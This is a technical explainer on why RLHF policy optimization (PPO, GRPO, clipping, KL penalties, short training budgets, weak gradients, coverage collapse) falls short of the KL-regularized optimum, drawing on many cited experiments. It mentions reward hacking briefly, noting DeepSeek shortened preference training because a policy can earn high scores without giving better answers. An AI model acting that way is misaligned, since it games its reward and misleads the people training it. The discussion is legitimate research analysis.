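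The researchers tested whether this matters by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on math problems with GRPO, which uses the same kind of clipping as PPO. In the baseline run, most of the clipped tokens had probabilities below 0.15 under the sampling policy, and they tended to occur where the model was uncertain about the next token. When the researchers removed the clipping limits only for tokens with probabilities below 0.1, the model learned substantially faster.

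DAPO, a system for reasoning training that Yu and colleagues published in 2025, had already raised the upper limit because clipping holds back rare tokens. Qi and colleagues did the same in their baseline, with limits of 0.8 and 1.28. A token whose probability grows by a factor of 1.28 per batch goes from 1 percent to 50 percent in about 16 batches instead of 21.

The argument for raising the upper limit is that useful but rare tokens need room to become more likely. The experiment only partly supports this. Removing only the upper limit for rare tokens kept the model's outputs varied but did not speed up learning much. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but the reward later dropped as the outputs lost variety. Removing both limits worked best.

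Besides training on math problems, which is not RLHF, Qi and colleagues ran two experiments with a learned reward model, using Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They compared GRPO with their own method, DPPO, which turns off a token's gradient when the token's probability has changed too much in absolute terms, rather than as a ratio. In both experiments, DPPO raised the reward faster and ended with a higher reward.

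This comparison is probably the best evidence that ratio clipping holds back optimization in RLHF runs. It does not show by how much clipping increases the shortfall, because a policy can earn more reward by moving farther from the reference model. It also does not support removing limits altogether, because it compares two kinds of limit.

### When clipping changes the endpoint

Clipping can make a policy get stuck on suboptimal actions, where more training does not help. Hsu and colleagues showed this in a small example where the policy chooses among 100 actions. Half of them give no reward, one gives an average reward of 1, and the rest give about 0.5. PPO with clipping got stuck on the 0.5 actions in about half of the runs.

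Clipping largely ignores the size of an advantage. Given enough gradient steps on a batch, PPO raises the probability of any sampled action with a positive advantage to about 1.2 times its old value. If the first few batches miss the best action, the probabilities of mediocre ones grow by about 20 percent each time, and the best action becomes less and less likely to be sampled. With a KL penalty toward the sampling policy instead of clipping, a small advantage raises an action's probability only a little.

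Reducing the learning rate by a factor of 100 helped, but PPO with clipping still failed in 15 percent of runs, while PPO with the KL penalty succeeded in all 20. But with 1,000 actions, even PPO with the penalty found the best action in only about 30 percent of runs, compared with less than 10 percent for clipping.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models, because the example has no penalty for diverging from a reference model. In RLHF, that penalty works against this kind of lock-in, since a response gets a bonus when it becomes less likely than it is under the reference model. But PPO can apply the bonus only when it samples the response.

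Some models get better at math when training rewards their answers at random. Without clipping, random rewards give an expected gradient of zero, so something else must explain a steady improvement. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over whether clipping is the cause. Shao and colleagues conjectured that clipping favors behavior to which the model already gives high probability, while Chen and colleagues argued that this bias does not explain the gains.

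Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints of one model on the same responses with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained an average of 13.7 percentage points and the earlier one gained 2.9, so the starting checkpoint matters. The comparison does not isolate the effect of clipping, and the dispute remains open.

### Reused and stale batches

Each gradient step on a batch moves the policy farther from the version that generated the batch, so the probability ratios spread out from 1 and more tokens reach the clipping limits. The number of inner epochs and the number of minibatches per batch therefore both affect how much clipping matters.

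Using an older batch has the same effect. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) studies asynchronous training, in which some machines generate responses while others update the policy. By the time a response reaches the training code, the policy may have changed several times, and some ratios may be outside the clipping range before the first step.

Ratios can differ from 1 even when the weights have not changed since the text was generated. Many systems generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and small numerical differences between the two give slightly different probabilities. Qi and colleagues found that this makes the ratios of rare tokens especially erratic. Clipping can then remove a rare token's gradient because of numerical error alone.

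The same conditions also increase the need for some limit on updates. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 math problems that the starting model was known to be able to solve, so a stable method should eventually solve all of them. Methods with no limit on how far token probabilities could move eventually collapsed, even with very small learning rates. One of these methods was CISPO. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) describes CISPO as keeping every token's gradient and restricting only extreme ratios.

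At most 0.5 percent of updates caused the instability. Each of these lowered the probability of a token in a poorly rated response by more than 0.5, and blocking only those updates kept training stable.

Ahmadian and colleagues removed clipping without any harm, but under different conditions. Their runs took two small steps on each batch. The collapses came with a growing mismatch between the program that generated the text and the one that trained the model.

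Engineers often recompute the ratio's denominator with the training program, using the same weights that generated the batch. This removes numerical differences between the training and generation programs from the ratios, but the responses were still sampled from the generation program's slightly different probabilities. Training collapsed when Qi and colleagues made only this change to a previously stable version of DPPO.

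Liu (2026) shows in *The Issue of Data Drifting in PPO* that when a KL penalty rather than clipping limits the update, the new policy is typically biased toward answers that are common in the data. Suppose two answers each have probability 0.5 under the policy in the denominator, their advantages are 1 and −1, and the penalty weight is 1. If the data contain both equally often, Liu's formula gives the better answer a new probability of 0.88. With the same rewards, the new probability is 0.96 if the better answer makes up 80 percent of the data and 0.84 if it makes up 20 percent.

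### PPO with two KL penalties

He and colleagues make a different case against clipping. They argue that PPO confines the policy to the overlap of two regions, one around the reference model and one around the sampling policy. As training moves the sampling policy away from the reference model, the overlap shrinks, and policies with high rewards end up outside it.

The overlap limits what PPO can do with a single batch, but it is a less convincing explanation of where training ends. The region around the sampling policy moves with every batch, so many small updates can reach a policy that one update cannot. The KL penalty also sets no fixed limit on how far the policy can move from the reference model, since a large enough gain in reward can outweigh the penalty.

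Their proposed remedy is to replace or supplement clipping with a second KL penalty. Call the total penalty weight τ, and let a share α of it apply to the reference model and the rest to the sampling policy. He and colleagues prove that the best next policy is proportional to

π_ref^α · π_old^(1−α) · exp(r/τ).

The two penalties thus act like one penalty toward a blend of the reference model and the sampling policy. What happens when PPO repeats this update follows from taking logarithms. If each update is exact, a plot of log(π/π_ref) against reward is a straight line after n updates, with slope

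(1/β) · (1 − (1 − α)^n), where β = ατ.

The slope approaches 1/β, so the policy approaches the ordinary tilted optimum for penalty weight β. The second penalty changes only how fast the policy gets there. With α = 0.3, the slope is 51 percent of its final value after two updates and 97 percent after ten. In the three-response example, two such updates produce almost exactly the intermediate policy.

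He et al. compared standard PPO with two versions that had both penalties, one with clipping and one without. They trained Qwen2-7B to give helpful answers. A larger model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, supplied the rewards on a scale from 1 to 10 and judged the results.

| | PPO | Two penalties, no clipping | Two penalties and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 9.070 | 9.522 | 9.581 |
| Win rate against reference model | 80.87% | 88.40% | 90.37% |
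| Win rate against PPO | – | 58.52% | 60.39% |
| Inner epochs | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.000003 |
| Penalty weight toward reference model (β) | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

Both new versions did better than PPO, but this is weak evidence about clipping because other settings also differed, as the lower half of the table shows. Their penalty toward the reference model was three to five times weaker than PPO's, so their tilted optima had higher rewards. They also used a higher learning rate and made one pass over each batch instead of four.

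To account for the difference in penalty weights, the researchers trained each version at several values of τ and plotted reward against KL divergence. The versions with two penalties earned more reward at the same divergence, and the gap widened as the divergence grew. PPO therefore fell short of the best achievable tradeoff in those runs. But the versions still differed in number of epochs and learning rate, and either could explain the gap.

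The version with clipping scored 0.06 points higher than the version without it, which suggests that clipping was not the main obstacle. This evidence is weak because the difference is small and α was 0.9 in one version and 0.3 in the other.

In another experiment, which changed fewer things at once, He and colleagues kept both penalties but reversed the direction of the KL divergence between the policy and the sampling policy. Training became steadier, but the final reward was lower across three random seeds, which they attribute to overly cautious updates. The way a method limits its updates can therefore affect how far a run gets in a fixed amount of training. Measuring the effect of clipping itself would require comparing the average returns of two PPO runs that differ only in whether clipping is on, with the same β, learning rate and number of epochs.

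## Few passes over each batch and limited training budgets

In most RLHF runs, PPO takes only a few gradient steps on each batch, so few probability ratios move far enough to be clipped. The runs are also short, often a few hundred batches. So few updates could leave a policy short of the KL-regularized optimum even without clipping.

### From one gradient step to several

If PPO takes a single gradient step on each batch, every ratio is still 1 when the gradient is computed, so the gradient is the average of Â · ∇log π(token). This is the plain policy gradient, which raises or lowers the log-probability of each sampled token in proportion to the token's advantage. The only part of PPO that still has an effect is the critic, which helps estimate the advantages.

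One inner epoch can still contain several gradient steps, because many teams split each batch into minibatches and take a step on each.

Further passes reuse the same responses, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes PPO's better data efficiency than older actor-critic methods to this reuse. From the second step on, the ratio corrects for the samples having come from an earlier version of the policy, so a token that has become twice as likely gets twice the weight. PPO does not correct the advantages, which it computes once per batch using the KL penalties and the critic's predictions from before the first step.

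In the three-response example, these old advantages quickly become misleading. The starting advantages of −0.11 for A, 0.89 for B and 1.89 for C include no KL penalty. Without clipping, PPO would estimate the gain from a new policy by averaging these three numbers, weighted by the new policy's probabilities.

| New policy | Estimated gain in the objective | Actual gain | Effective sample size per 1,000 responses |
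|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate policy | 0.212 | 0.150 | 700 |
| Tilted optimum | 0.722 | 0.264 | 125 |
| Always C | 1.890 | −0.413 | 10 |

The estimate is fairly good for the intermediate policy and badly wrong for "always C", the policy it ranks highest. The last column gives the number of fresh responses that would be as informative as 1,000 old ones, by a standard rule of thumb. For "always C" that number is 10, because only about 10 of the old responses are C.

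The first few steps on a batch are reliable, but later ones depend on stale advantages and fewer and fewer relevant samples. A new batch fixes both problems, but generating it takes more compute.

### Published training budgets

The table below compares five runs, the first three of which are historical. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) describes models trained to summarize Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, and *Llama 2* (2023) describes Meta's chat models.

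The two newer runs used GRPO. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which learned to reason from automatically checked answers, and *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a vision-language model trained mostly on perception tasks.

| Run | Sampled responses | Responses per batch | Inner epochs | Gradient steps per batch | Learning rate (millionths) | β | End of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
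| Stiennon and colleagues, 1.3B model | 1,000,000 | 512 | 4 | At least 4 | 15, falling | 0.05 | Fixed length |
| InstructGPT, 175B model | 256,000 | 512 | 1 | 8 | 2.55 or 3.74 | 0.02 | Fixed length, with checkpoints chosen by human ratings |
| *Llama 2* | 102,400 to 204,800 | 512 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.01 or 0.005 | Early stopping on held-out prompts |
| R1-Zero | 5,300,000 | 8,192 | 1 | 16 | 3 | 0.001 | 10,400 gradient steps |
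| Leum-VL | 468,000 | 3,120 | 1 | 1 | 1, falling to 0.1 | 0 | 150 gradient steps |

InstructGPT's training run sampled 256,000 responses in 500 batches of 512. Each batch was split into eight minibatches, for a total of 4,000 gradient steps. The training set had 31,144 prompts, so the run made about eight passes over them and sampled about eight responses per prompt. If a prompt's best response has a probability of 1 percent, as C does in the example, eight samples include it only about 8 percent of the time.

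PPO did far more optimization in the simulated robot tasks that Schulman and colleagues designed it for. They made 10 passes over each batch of 2,048 time steps in minibatches of 64, which gives 320 gradient steps per batch and about 156,000 over a benchmark run of a million time steps. The learning rate was also about 100 times InstructGPT's.

The learning rate times the number of steps roughly limits how far each weight can move, because the Adam optimizer changes each weight by at most about the learning rate per step. This product is about 0.015 for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT and about 47 for the robot policies. The difference is weak evidence about the shortfall, because tiny changes to billions of weights can add up to a very different policy, and language models start from a much better policy than an untrained robot controller does.

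In the summarization work by Stiennon and colleagues, the PPO run made about 3.7 passes over its prompts, which came from a set of 287,790 posts before 5 percent were held out. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of that work, overstates this as about 8.56 passes by using the size of the supervised training set, which had 116,722 posts.

The word "step" causes even more confusion. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains models to use search tools, a step is one batch of 1,280 responses with four inner epochs, or 80 gradient updates. Its 500 steps therefore contain 40,000 updates, ten times InstructGPT's total, but cover only three quarters of the prompts once. The schedule in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) has only 140 steps, but it makes about 20 passes over 7,500 math problems and samples 1.1 million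 responses. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compares runs by the number of samples they need to reach a given performance, which is more meaningful than counting steps.

Some recent runs are still small by that count. *Tmax* (2026), an open recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, uses 500 steps with 256 responses each, or 128,000 in total. Its learning rate is one millionth and β is zero.

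R1-Zero sampled about 20 times as many responses as InstructGPT, but none of its rewards came from a learned reward model. The final DeepSeek-R1 model trained on preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage. DeepSeek kept this training short because more of it risked reward hacking, in which the policy earns high scores without giving better answers. If the batch size stayed at 512, those steps used about 205,000 responses, as many as the longest Llama 2 run, so the part of training that most resembles RLHF had hardly grown in two years.

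### The cost of a response and the information in it

Generation is slow because a language model has to produce a response one token at a time, whereas during training it can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), an energy study of the open Olmo 3 models, found that generation took most of the time and energy in reinforcement learning. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), generating responses used about 5 times as much compute as training on them for the 32-billion-parameter model, and about 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter model.

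This is a good reason to keep runs short, but it does not explain why engineers make so few passes over each batch. If anything, the compute needed to generate responses is a reason to reuse them. At Olmo 3's ratios, a second pass would increase total compute by about 17 percent for the larger model and 7 percent for the smaller one. Engineers who forgo extra gradient steps that need so little additional compute presumably expect them to help little or cause trouble.

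Generation takes less time relative to training when responses are short. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a model to write formal proofs of at most 512 tokens. Generating and checking a batch took about 120 seconds, and each training pass took about 70, so a second pass made every iteration 37 percent longer.

Even when compute is plentiful, each response carries little information about what to change, because the whole response gets a single score and a low score does not show which sentence caused it. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, provides a correct next token at every position.

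A reward that only marks an answer as right or wrong provides at most one bit of information per response. If the model succeeds 1 percent of the time, the average is 0.08 bits. R1-Zero's 5.3 million correctness checks therefore provided at most about 0.7 megabytes of information, although responses could be as long as 65,536 tokens. Scores from a learned reward model can take many more values, but they also contain errors.

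With so little information per response, the gradient from a small batch is mostly noise. *Knowing When to Ask* argues that training normally makes less than one pass over the prompts because this noise, rather than a lack of new prompts, limits learning. The noise also makes it risky to compensate for a short run with a high learning rate. But a low information rate does not guarantee a large shortfall, since some changes, such as making a model more cheerful, require few bits, though teaching it a new kind of proof may require many more.

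### Experiments with more gradient steps

Ouyang and colleagues ran one of the few comparisons of gradient steps per batch on actual RLHF. They kept the batch at 512 responses and tried minibatches of 8, 16, 32 and 64, which give 64, 32, 16 and 8 gradient steps per pass. Human ratings were best with 16 steps, slightly ahead of the 8 they used because larger minibatches made better use of their hardware. By this measure, InstructGPT was trained with slightly too few steps per batch, but many more steps did not help. Smaller minibatches also have noisier gradients, which could hide a benefit from the extra steps.

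They also searched over learning rates. For the smaller models, all runs above about 8e-6 diverged unless the researchers mixed in gradients from pretraining text. He, Fried and Welleck also found that the learning rate they took from earlier work, 5e-6, was unstable, so they reduced it to 1e-6. Neither team could make up for a short run just by raising the learning rate.

The proof-writing experiment is more informative about repeated passes. He, Fried and Welleck trained on 9,600 theorems with GRPO, going through the theorems once and sampling 32 attempts at each. With one pass over each batch, training mostly reinforced correct proofs that were already likely under the model and almost never raised the probability of correct proofs that were rare within their group.

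More passes helped because of clipping. During the first steps, the likely proofs reach the clipping limit and stop contributing gradient, so later steps act mainly on rare proofs still inside the limit. The bias toward likely proofs remained, but the updates became strong enough to raise the rare ones too.

| Training | Theorems solved at least once in 32 attempts | Gain over no training |
|---|---|---|
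| None | 7,707 | – |
| One inner epoch, β = 0.02 | 7,860 | 153 |
| Two inner epochs, β = 0.10 | 8,008 | 301 |
| Three inner epochs, β = 0.10 | 8,006 | 299 |

The second pass came with a fivefold increase in β, so the table alone does not show the separate effect of each change. The researchers therefore ran a control with the higher β and one pass. On held-out theorems, this run avoided the losses that GRPO otherwise caused when the model had hundreds of attempts, but it barely improved on the starting model, so most of the gain on those theorems seems to come from the extra pass.

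This is fairly strong evidence that one pass can leave useful information in a batch. But a third pass did not increase the number of theorems solved, and training became unstable with four passes. The results also count theorems solved in many attempts, and that number can rise without any gain in the KL-regularized objective.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compared one and three inner epochs on programming problems. GRPO with three epochs and a very wide clipping range reached 17.8 percent accuracy, the best result in the comparison, and stayed stable for the roughly 100 steps of the run. But when the reward measured the model's own confidence rather than correctness, three epochs mostly made training collapse sooner, because extra passes speed up whatever behavior the reward encourages, including bad behavior.

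A larger collection of runs, however, favors a single gradient step per batch. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reviews 74 logged runs of PPO and a related method on math problems. Of the 29 runs with more than one step per batch, 23 (79 percent) collapsed or diverged. Of the 45 with a single step, 8 (18 percent) did, and all seven ordinary PPO runs in this group were stable. The runs came from the development of a new method rather than a controlled experiment, and they also differed in batch size and reward, but the gap is large enough that most engineers would still choose a single step.

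Earlier RLHF work did not always find extra passes dangerous. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) lists a larger number of inner epochs among the improved settings for Anthropic's later models. The safe number of passes probably depends on response length, learning rate and reward type, but nobody seems to have studied this systematically for RLHF.

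The instability may come from fitting the policy too closely to one small set of samples, rather than from the number of gradient steps. *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) tested two ways to take more steps in standard reinforcement learning tasks, outside language modeling: making more passes over the newest batch, or mixing that batch with earlier ones for the same total number of steps. Both learned equally fast at first, but repeated passes became unstable as the number of steps grew, while mixing in older samples did not.

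Language models can also learn from old samples if the training method is adjusted. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) describes training models for 4,096 updates with only four rounds of generation, or 1,024 updates per round. To make this work, the researchers changed GRPO's clipping range and blocked some updates from poorly rated responses. Taking one step per batch is therefore a cautious default, and better methods may get more optimization from the same responses.

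### When a short run stops short

A small number of gradient steps shows that a policy stopped short of the optimum only if the objective was still rising when training ended. Published runs differ in this respect.

Olmo 3 is a clear example of a run that ended early. Its developers released a reasoning model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued to 2,300 steps and improved its math and instruction-following scores. They stopped because of limited compute and wrote that performance "had not yet fully saturated". Benchmark scores are not the training objective, but they would probably not have risen this much if the objective had converged by step 750.

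*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on math problems, and accuracy on the training problems rose from 7 percent to 41 percent in the first 50 steps. It leveled off between 50 and 54 percent after about 150 steps and was still 50 percent at step 460. The learning rate was constant, so its schedule could not have caused the plateau. Roughly the last two-thirds of the run did not improve accuracy. Yet about half of the model's answers were still wrong, so the policy may have stalled well below the best achievable reward.

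InstructGPT falls between these cases. Ouyang and colleagues found no benefit from training the 1.3-billion-parameter version for more than 256,000 responses, and scores on two reading-comprehension tests fell when they doubled the training length. But they were looking for the most useful model, and a model can stop becoming more useful while its training objective is still rising.

For Anthropic's 2022 models, Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001 and reported divergences typically below 100 nats, so the penalty usually subtracted at most about 0.1 points from the reward. On their reward model's scale, a 0.1-point increase raises the predicted chance that people prefer a response from 50 to 52.5 percent. They wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

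Reward in these runs grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, so the objective follows a·√KL − 0.001·KL for some constant a and peaks where √KL = a/0.002. A peak at 100 nats would require a = 0.02, and the whole run would then have gained only 0.2 points of reward, which corresponds to a 55 percent chance of beating the starting model. Bai and colleagues report much larger improvements, so the objective was very likely still rising when they stopped. They separately concluded that an earlier version was probably "under-optimized" for helpfulness, although it had been optimized too far for harmlessness.

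How researchers choose β is another sign of incomplete optimization. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing RLHF methods cheaply, used 390 PPO batches and notes that a suitable β depends on the stopping criteria and the scale of the reward. The tilted optimum does not depend on when training stops, so if the best β changes with the length of the run, at least some of those runs must end before they converge. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), the researchers chose β "in an ad-hoc way" to reach a range of KL divergence they considered reasonable, with runs of at most 200,000 responses. Choosing β this way did not require the policy to converge.

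Leum-VL was trained without a KL penalty, yet its measured divergence from the reference model was still below 0.3 after 150 gradient steps. Without that penalty, a fully optimized policy would always give a highest-scoring response. It could end within 0.3 nats of the reference model only if the reference model already gave such responses a probability of about 74 percent, on a geometric average over prompts, which seems unlikely for a model that needed further training. If the figure is an average per token, as in many training logs, the divergence over a whole response could be many times larger and this calculation would not apply. Either way, the policy stayed close to its starting point because of the short, cautious training and the rewards.

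## Weak learning signals and good answers that become rare

Training longer reduces the shortfall only if the gradient still points toward the tilted optimum and is large enough to change the policy. The Qwen3-4B run in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* continued for about 300 steps after accuracy leveled off, with half of its answers still wrong. One possible cause of such a stall is that policy gradient methods weight each response by how often the policy produces it.

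The effect is easiest to see in a tabular policy, which stores one adjustable number, called a logit, for each response and makes the response's probability proportional to exp(logit). The gradient of the average reward with respect to the logit of response y is

π(y) · (r(y) − average reward).

At the start of the three-response example, the gradient is −0.099 for A, 0.080 for B and 0.019 for C. C has the highest reward and the largest advantage, but its gradient is the smallest in magnitude because the policy produces it only 1 percent of the time.

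### Prompts whose likely responses score the same

If nearly all of the policy's responses to a prompt earn the same reward, this gradient is close to zero for every response. The common responses have advantages near zero, and the responses with large advantages are too rare to contribute. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version that also covers neural networks. For rewards between −1 and 1,

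size of the gradient for a prompt ≤ 6 · L · γ · σ^(2/3),

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own responses to that prompt, L is the length of a response, and γ measures how strongly the next-token logits react to small changes in the weights. The average reward does not appear in the bound. The gradient is therefore just as small when all the likely responses are bad as when they are all good.

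PPO has the same problem because its gradient differs from the plain one by at most a constant times the distance between the policy and the sampling policy. That distance is zero at the start of each batch. The Adam optimizer does not help much because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes almost nothing compared with the others.

Supervised fine-tuning avoids this weakness because it raises the log-probability of a given answer. In a tabular policy, the gradient on that answer's logit is 1 − π(y), which is largest when the answer is rare. In a simplified setting with linear models, Razin and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning needs time at least proportional to 1/σ² to learn the correct answer, while supervised training needs time at most proportional to log(1/σ). For σ = 0.01, these bounds are 10,000 and 4.6, ignoring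 constants.

A small gradient can occur with either a small or a large shortfall, depending on β. Suppose the reference model gives a response with reward 2 a probability of 0.0001, and all its other responses have reward 0. Then σ is 0.02, and the gradient on the good response's logit is 0.0002 at the start, whatever the value of β. With β = 0.5, the tilted optimum gives the good response a probability of only 0.5 percent, and the initial shortfall is 0.0025. With β = 0.1, the optimum gives it more than 99.99 percent and the shortfall is 1.08, so the weak gradient keeps the policy from reaching a much better one.

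### Evidence from text generation

Razin and colleagues looked for the problem in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base as starting models. In three of the datasets (NarrativeQA, ToTTo and CommonGen), a noticeable share of inputs had σ near zero and a low average reward. The starting model often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so its likely outputs all scored about equally badly.

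PPO changed the rewards of low-σ inputs less than those of other inputs. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between an input's initial σ and the change in its average reward was 0.48 under PPO and 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning. PPO also did worse relative to supervised fine-tuning on the datasets with more low-σ inputs.

These correlations could also arise because PPO seldom samples good outputs when they are rare, which makes its estimate of the gradient poor even if the true gradient is large. To separate the two effects, the researchers used classification tasks with at most ten labels, where they could compute the exact gradient by checking the reward of every label. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per input. Then they rewarded a single correct label, which for some inputs was not among those the model had learned to give.

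Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning could not reach a high reward on those inputs in a reasonable time, although it did on the rest. Supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward on both groups. This is good evidence that weak gradients can stall training even without sampling noise.

The researchers also tried the obvious fixes on NarrativeQA. The table gives the average reward on the training inputs.

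| Training | Reward |
|---|---|
| PPO with default settings | 0.101 |
| PPO, best of three higher learning rates | 0.053 |
| PPO, best of three higher sampling temperatures | 0.077 |
| PPO, best of three entropy bonuses | 0.080 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO | 0.537 |

A higher learning rate scales every prompt's gradient by the same factor, so weak gradients stay weak relative to the others. Higher temperatures and entropy bonuses spread probability over more outputs, but a language model has so many possible outputs that most of the extra probability goes to useless ones.

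When the supervised phase used labels for only 1 percent of the inputs and ran for 40 percent of the usual steps, PPO still reached 96 percent of the reward that it reached after the full phase. Besides raising reward directly, supervised training made PPO's own gain in reward roughly 5 to 18 times larger than it was without a supervised phase.

Most RLHF runs start from a supervised model, so they avoid the worst of this problem. The experiments also used small models and no rewards learned from human feedback.

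### Accurate reward models that separate responses too little

A learned reward model gives graded scores, so exact ties are rare in RLHF, but it may still score the policy's likely responses too similarly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyzed this case for the KL-regularized objective. They prove that, with very small gradient steps, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

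(average variance of the reward)^(−1/3),

where the variance is σ² under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. A small gradient at the start would not be enough to prove this, because the gradient might grow quickly once training began. The proof shows that the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, which rules that out. The dependence is fairly weak, since a variance 1,000 times lower makes the proven minimum only ten times longer.

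Reward models are usually measured by accuracy, the share of response pairs they rank correctly, but an accurate model can still produce rewards with low variance. If it scores a good answer 0.501 and a bad one 0.500, it ranks them correctly but provides almost no gradient. For tabular policies, the researchers prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the gold reward. Training with a model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be much faster if that model scores one good response far above the rest.

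They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, a policy gradient method that replaces the critic with the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. The gold reward was the score from ArmoRM, an existing reward model. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. After they normalized the rewards to a common scale, the variance was 0.11 for the sixth model and 0.31 to 0.63 for the others.

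The five trained models ranked only 59 to 66 percent of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly, but training on the perfectly accurate sixth model raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. Across the six models, the correlation between variance and the gain after one epoch was 0.98 for the reward used in training and 0.83 for the gold reward.

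Six reward models are a small sample, especially since the researchers built one of them to have low variance. The advantage of the high-variance proxies also shrank with longer training, as the gold reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. A slow gain in reward is only indirect evidence of a shortfall, because reducing the spread of the scores at a fixed β also moves the tilted optimum closer to the reference model, so the policy doesn't have to change as much to reach it.

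The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. When Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 models with four public reward models, the reward model that produced the highest gold reward varied with the starting policy. A reward model that works well for one policy may therefore give another a nearly flat objective.

### How the best response can become rare

In the cases so far, good responses were hard to find from the start. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that training can also make a good response rare even if it was common at first. They call this coverage collapse.

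Their example has one prompt and a tabular policy. The best response has reward 1, the runner-up has reward 1 − 3ε for some small ε, and all other responses have reward 0. The target is for the average reward to come within ε of the maximum and stay there. The reference model gives the best response a probability of 1/6 and the runner-up 1/3, and it divides the remaining 1/2 equally among the other responses, of which there are about 1/ε.

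This is a favorable starting point, because a dozen samples from the reference model would include the best response 89 percent of the time. The policy then follows the exact gradient, with a learning rate of at most 0.2 and any value of β, including zero. PPO makes the same update on average if it takes one plain gradient step per batch and its advantages are accurate.

At the start, the average reward is about 0.5, so the best response and the runner-up have almost the same advantage. But the runner-up is twice as likely, so its logit rises almost twice as fast. Each worthless response is so rare that its logit barely moves. The worthless responses lose probability mainly because the runner-up's share of the total grows as its logit rises, and the best response loses probability for the same reason.

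As the policy shifts toward the runner-up, the average reward approaches 1 − 3ε, and the best response's advantage shrinks from about 0.5 toward 3ε. The best response's gradient is this advantage multiplied by its probability, and both are small, so recovery is extremely slow. Average reward rises at every step while the best response becomes rare, so a reward curve does not show the decline. Exact tilting would avoid the problem because it always raises the best response's probability by the largest factor.

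The table gives the limits that the theorem guarantees, with a learning rate of 0.2.

| ε | Reward gap to the runner-up | Best response's probability falls below | Minimum number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | no useful limit | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.26 percent | 680 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 1 in 10 billion | 57 billion |

The number of steps grows exponentially in 1/√ε, but the stall reduces reward only slightly in this construction. A policy that always gives the runner-up is 3ε below the maximum reward, and its shortfall on the KL-regularized objective is roughly 2ε to 3ε for any β that allows the target. In the last row, the policy takes 57 billion steps to gain less than 0.0003 of reward on a scale from 0 to 1, a gain usually much smaller than the errors of a learned reward model.

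Huang and colleagues also ran a milder example in which stalling leaves a larger shortfall. The runner-up has a reward of 0.8, the best response starts with a probability of 1/16, and β is about 0.042. The policy needed 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99, with a long plateau along the way. A policy that gives only the runner-up has a shortfall of about 0.13, almost a quarter of the initial shortfall of 0.56.

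The effect is weaker when the best response is clearly better than the others. In the three-response example with β = 0, small exact gradient steps raise C's probability from 1.0 to about 2.3 percent while A is still common. As B takes over, C's probability falls to about 1.5 percent, even though the average reward climbs from 0.65 to 0.98. C's probability then recovers. Its reward is twice B's, so its advantage never gets close to zero.

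### Why a fixed KL penalty does not prevent the collapse

The penalty for moving away from the reference model has to be weak for the policy to reach the target, so it may do little to protect a response that the reference model gives often.

To come within ε of the maximum, the policy must give the best response at least twice the probability of the runner-up. The reference model has them the other way round, with the runner-up twice as likely. Tilting multiplies the ratio of runner-up to best response by exp(−3ε/β), which must therefore be at most 1/4. This requires

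β ≤ 3ε / log 4 ≈ 2.2ε.

With ε = 0.001, β can be at most about 0.0022. When the best response becomes rarer than it is under the reference model, the KL term gives it a bonus of β times the log of the ratio of its reference probability to its current probability. Even when its probability has fallen to a thousandth of the reference value, this bonus is at most about 0.015. The gradient also multiplies the bonus by the response's tiny probability, so the KL penalty noticeably counteracts the decline only after most of the coverage is lost.

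The penalty still lowers the proven minimum number of steps at ε = 0.001, from about 4 × 10^25 to 680. Both figures are lower limits, so the true numbers may be larger.

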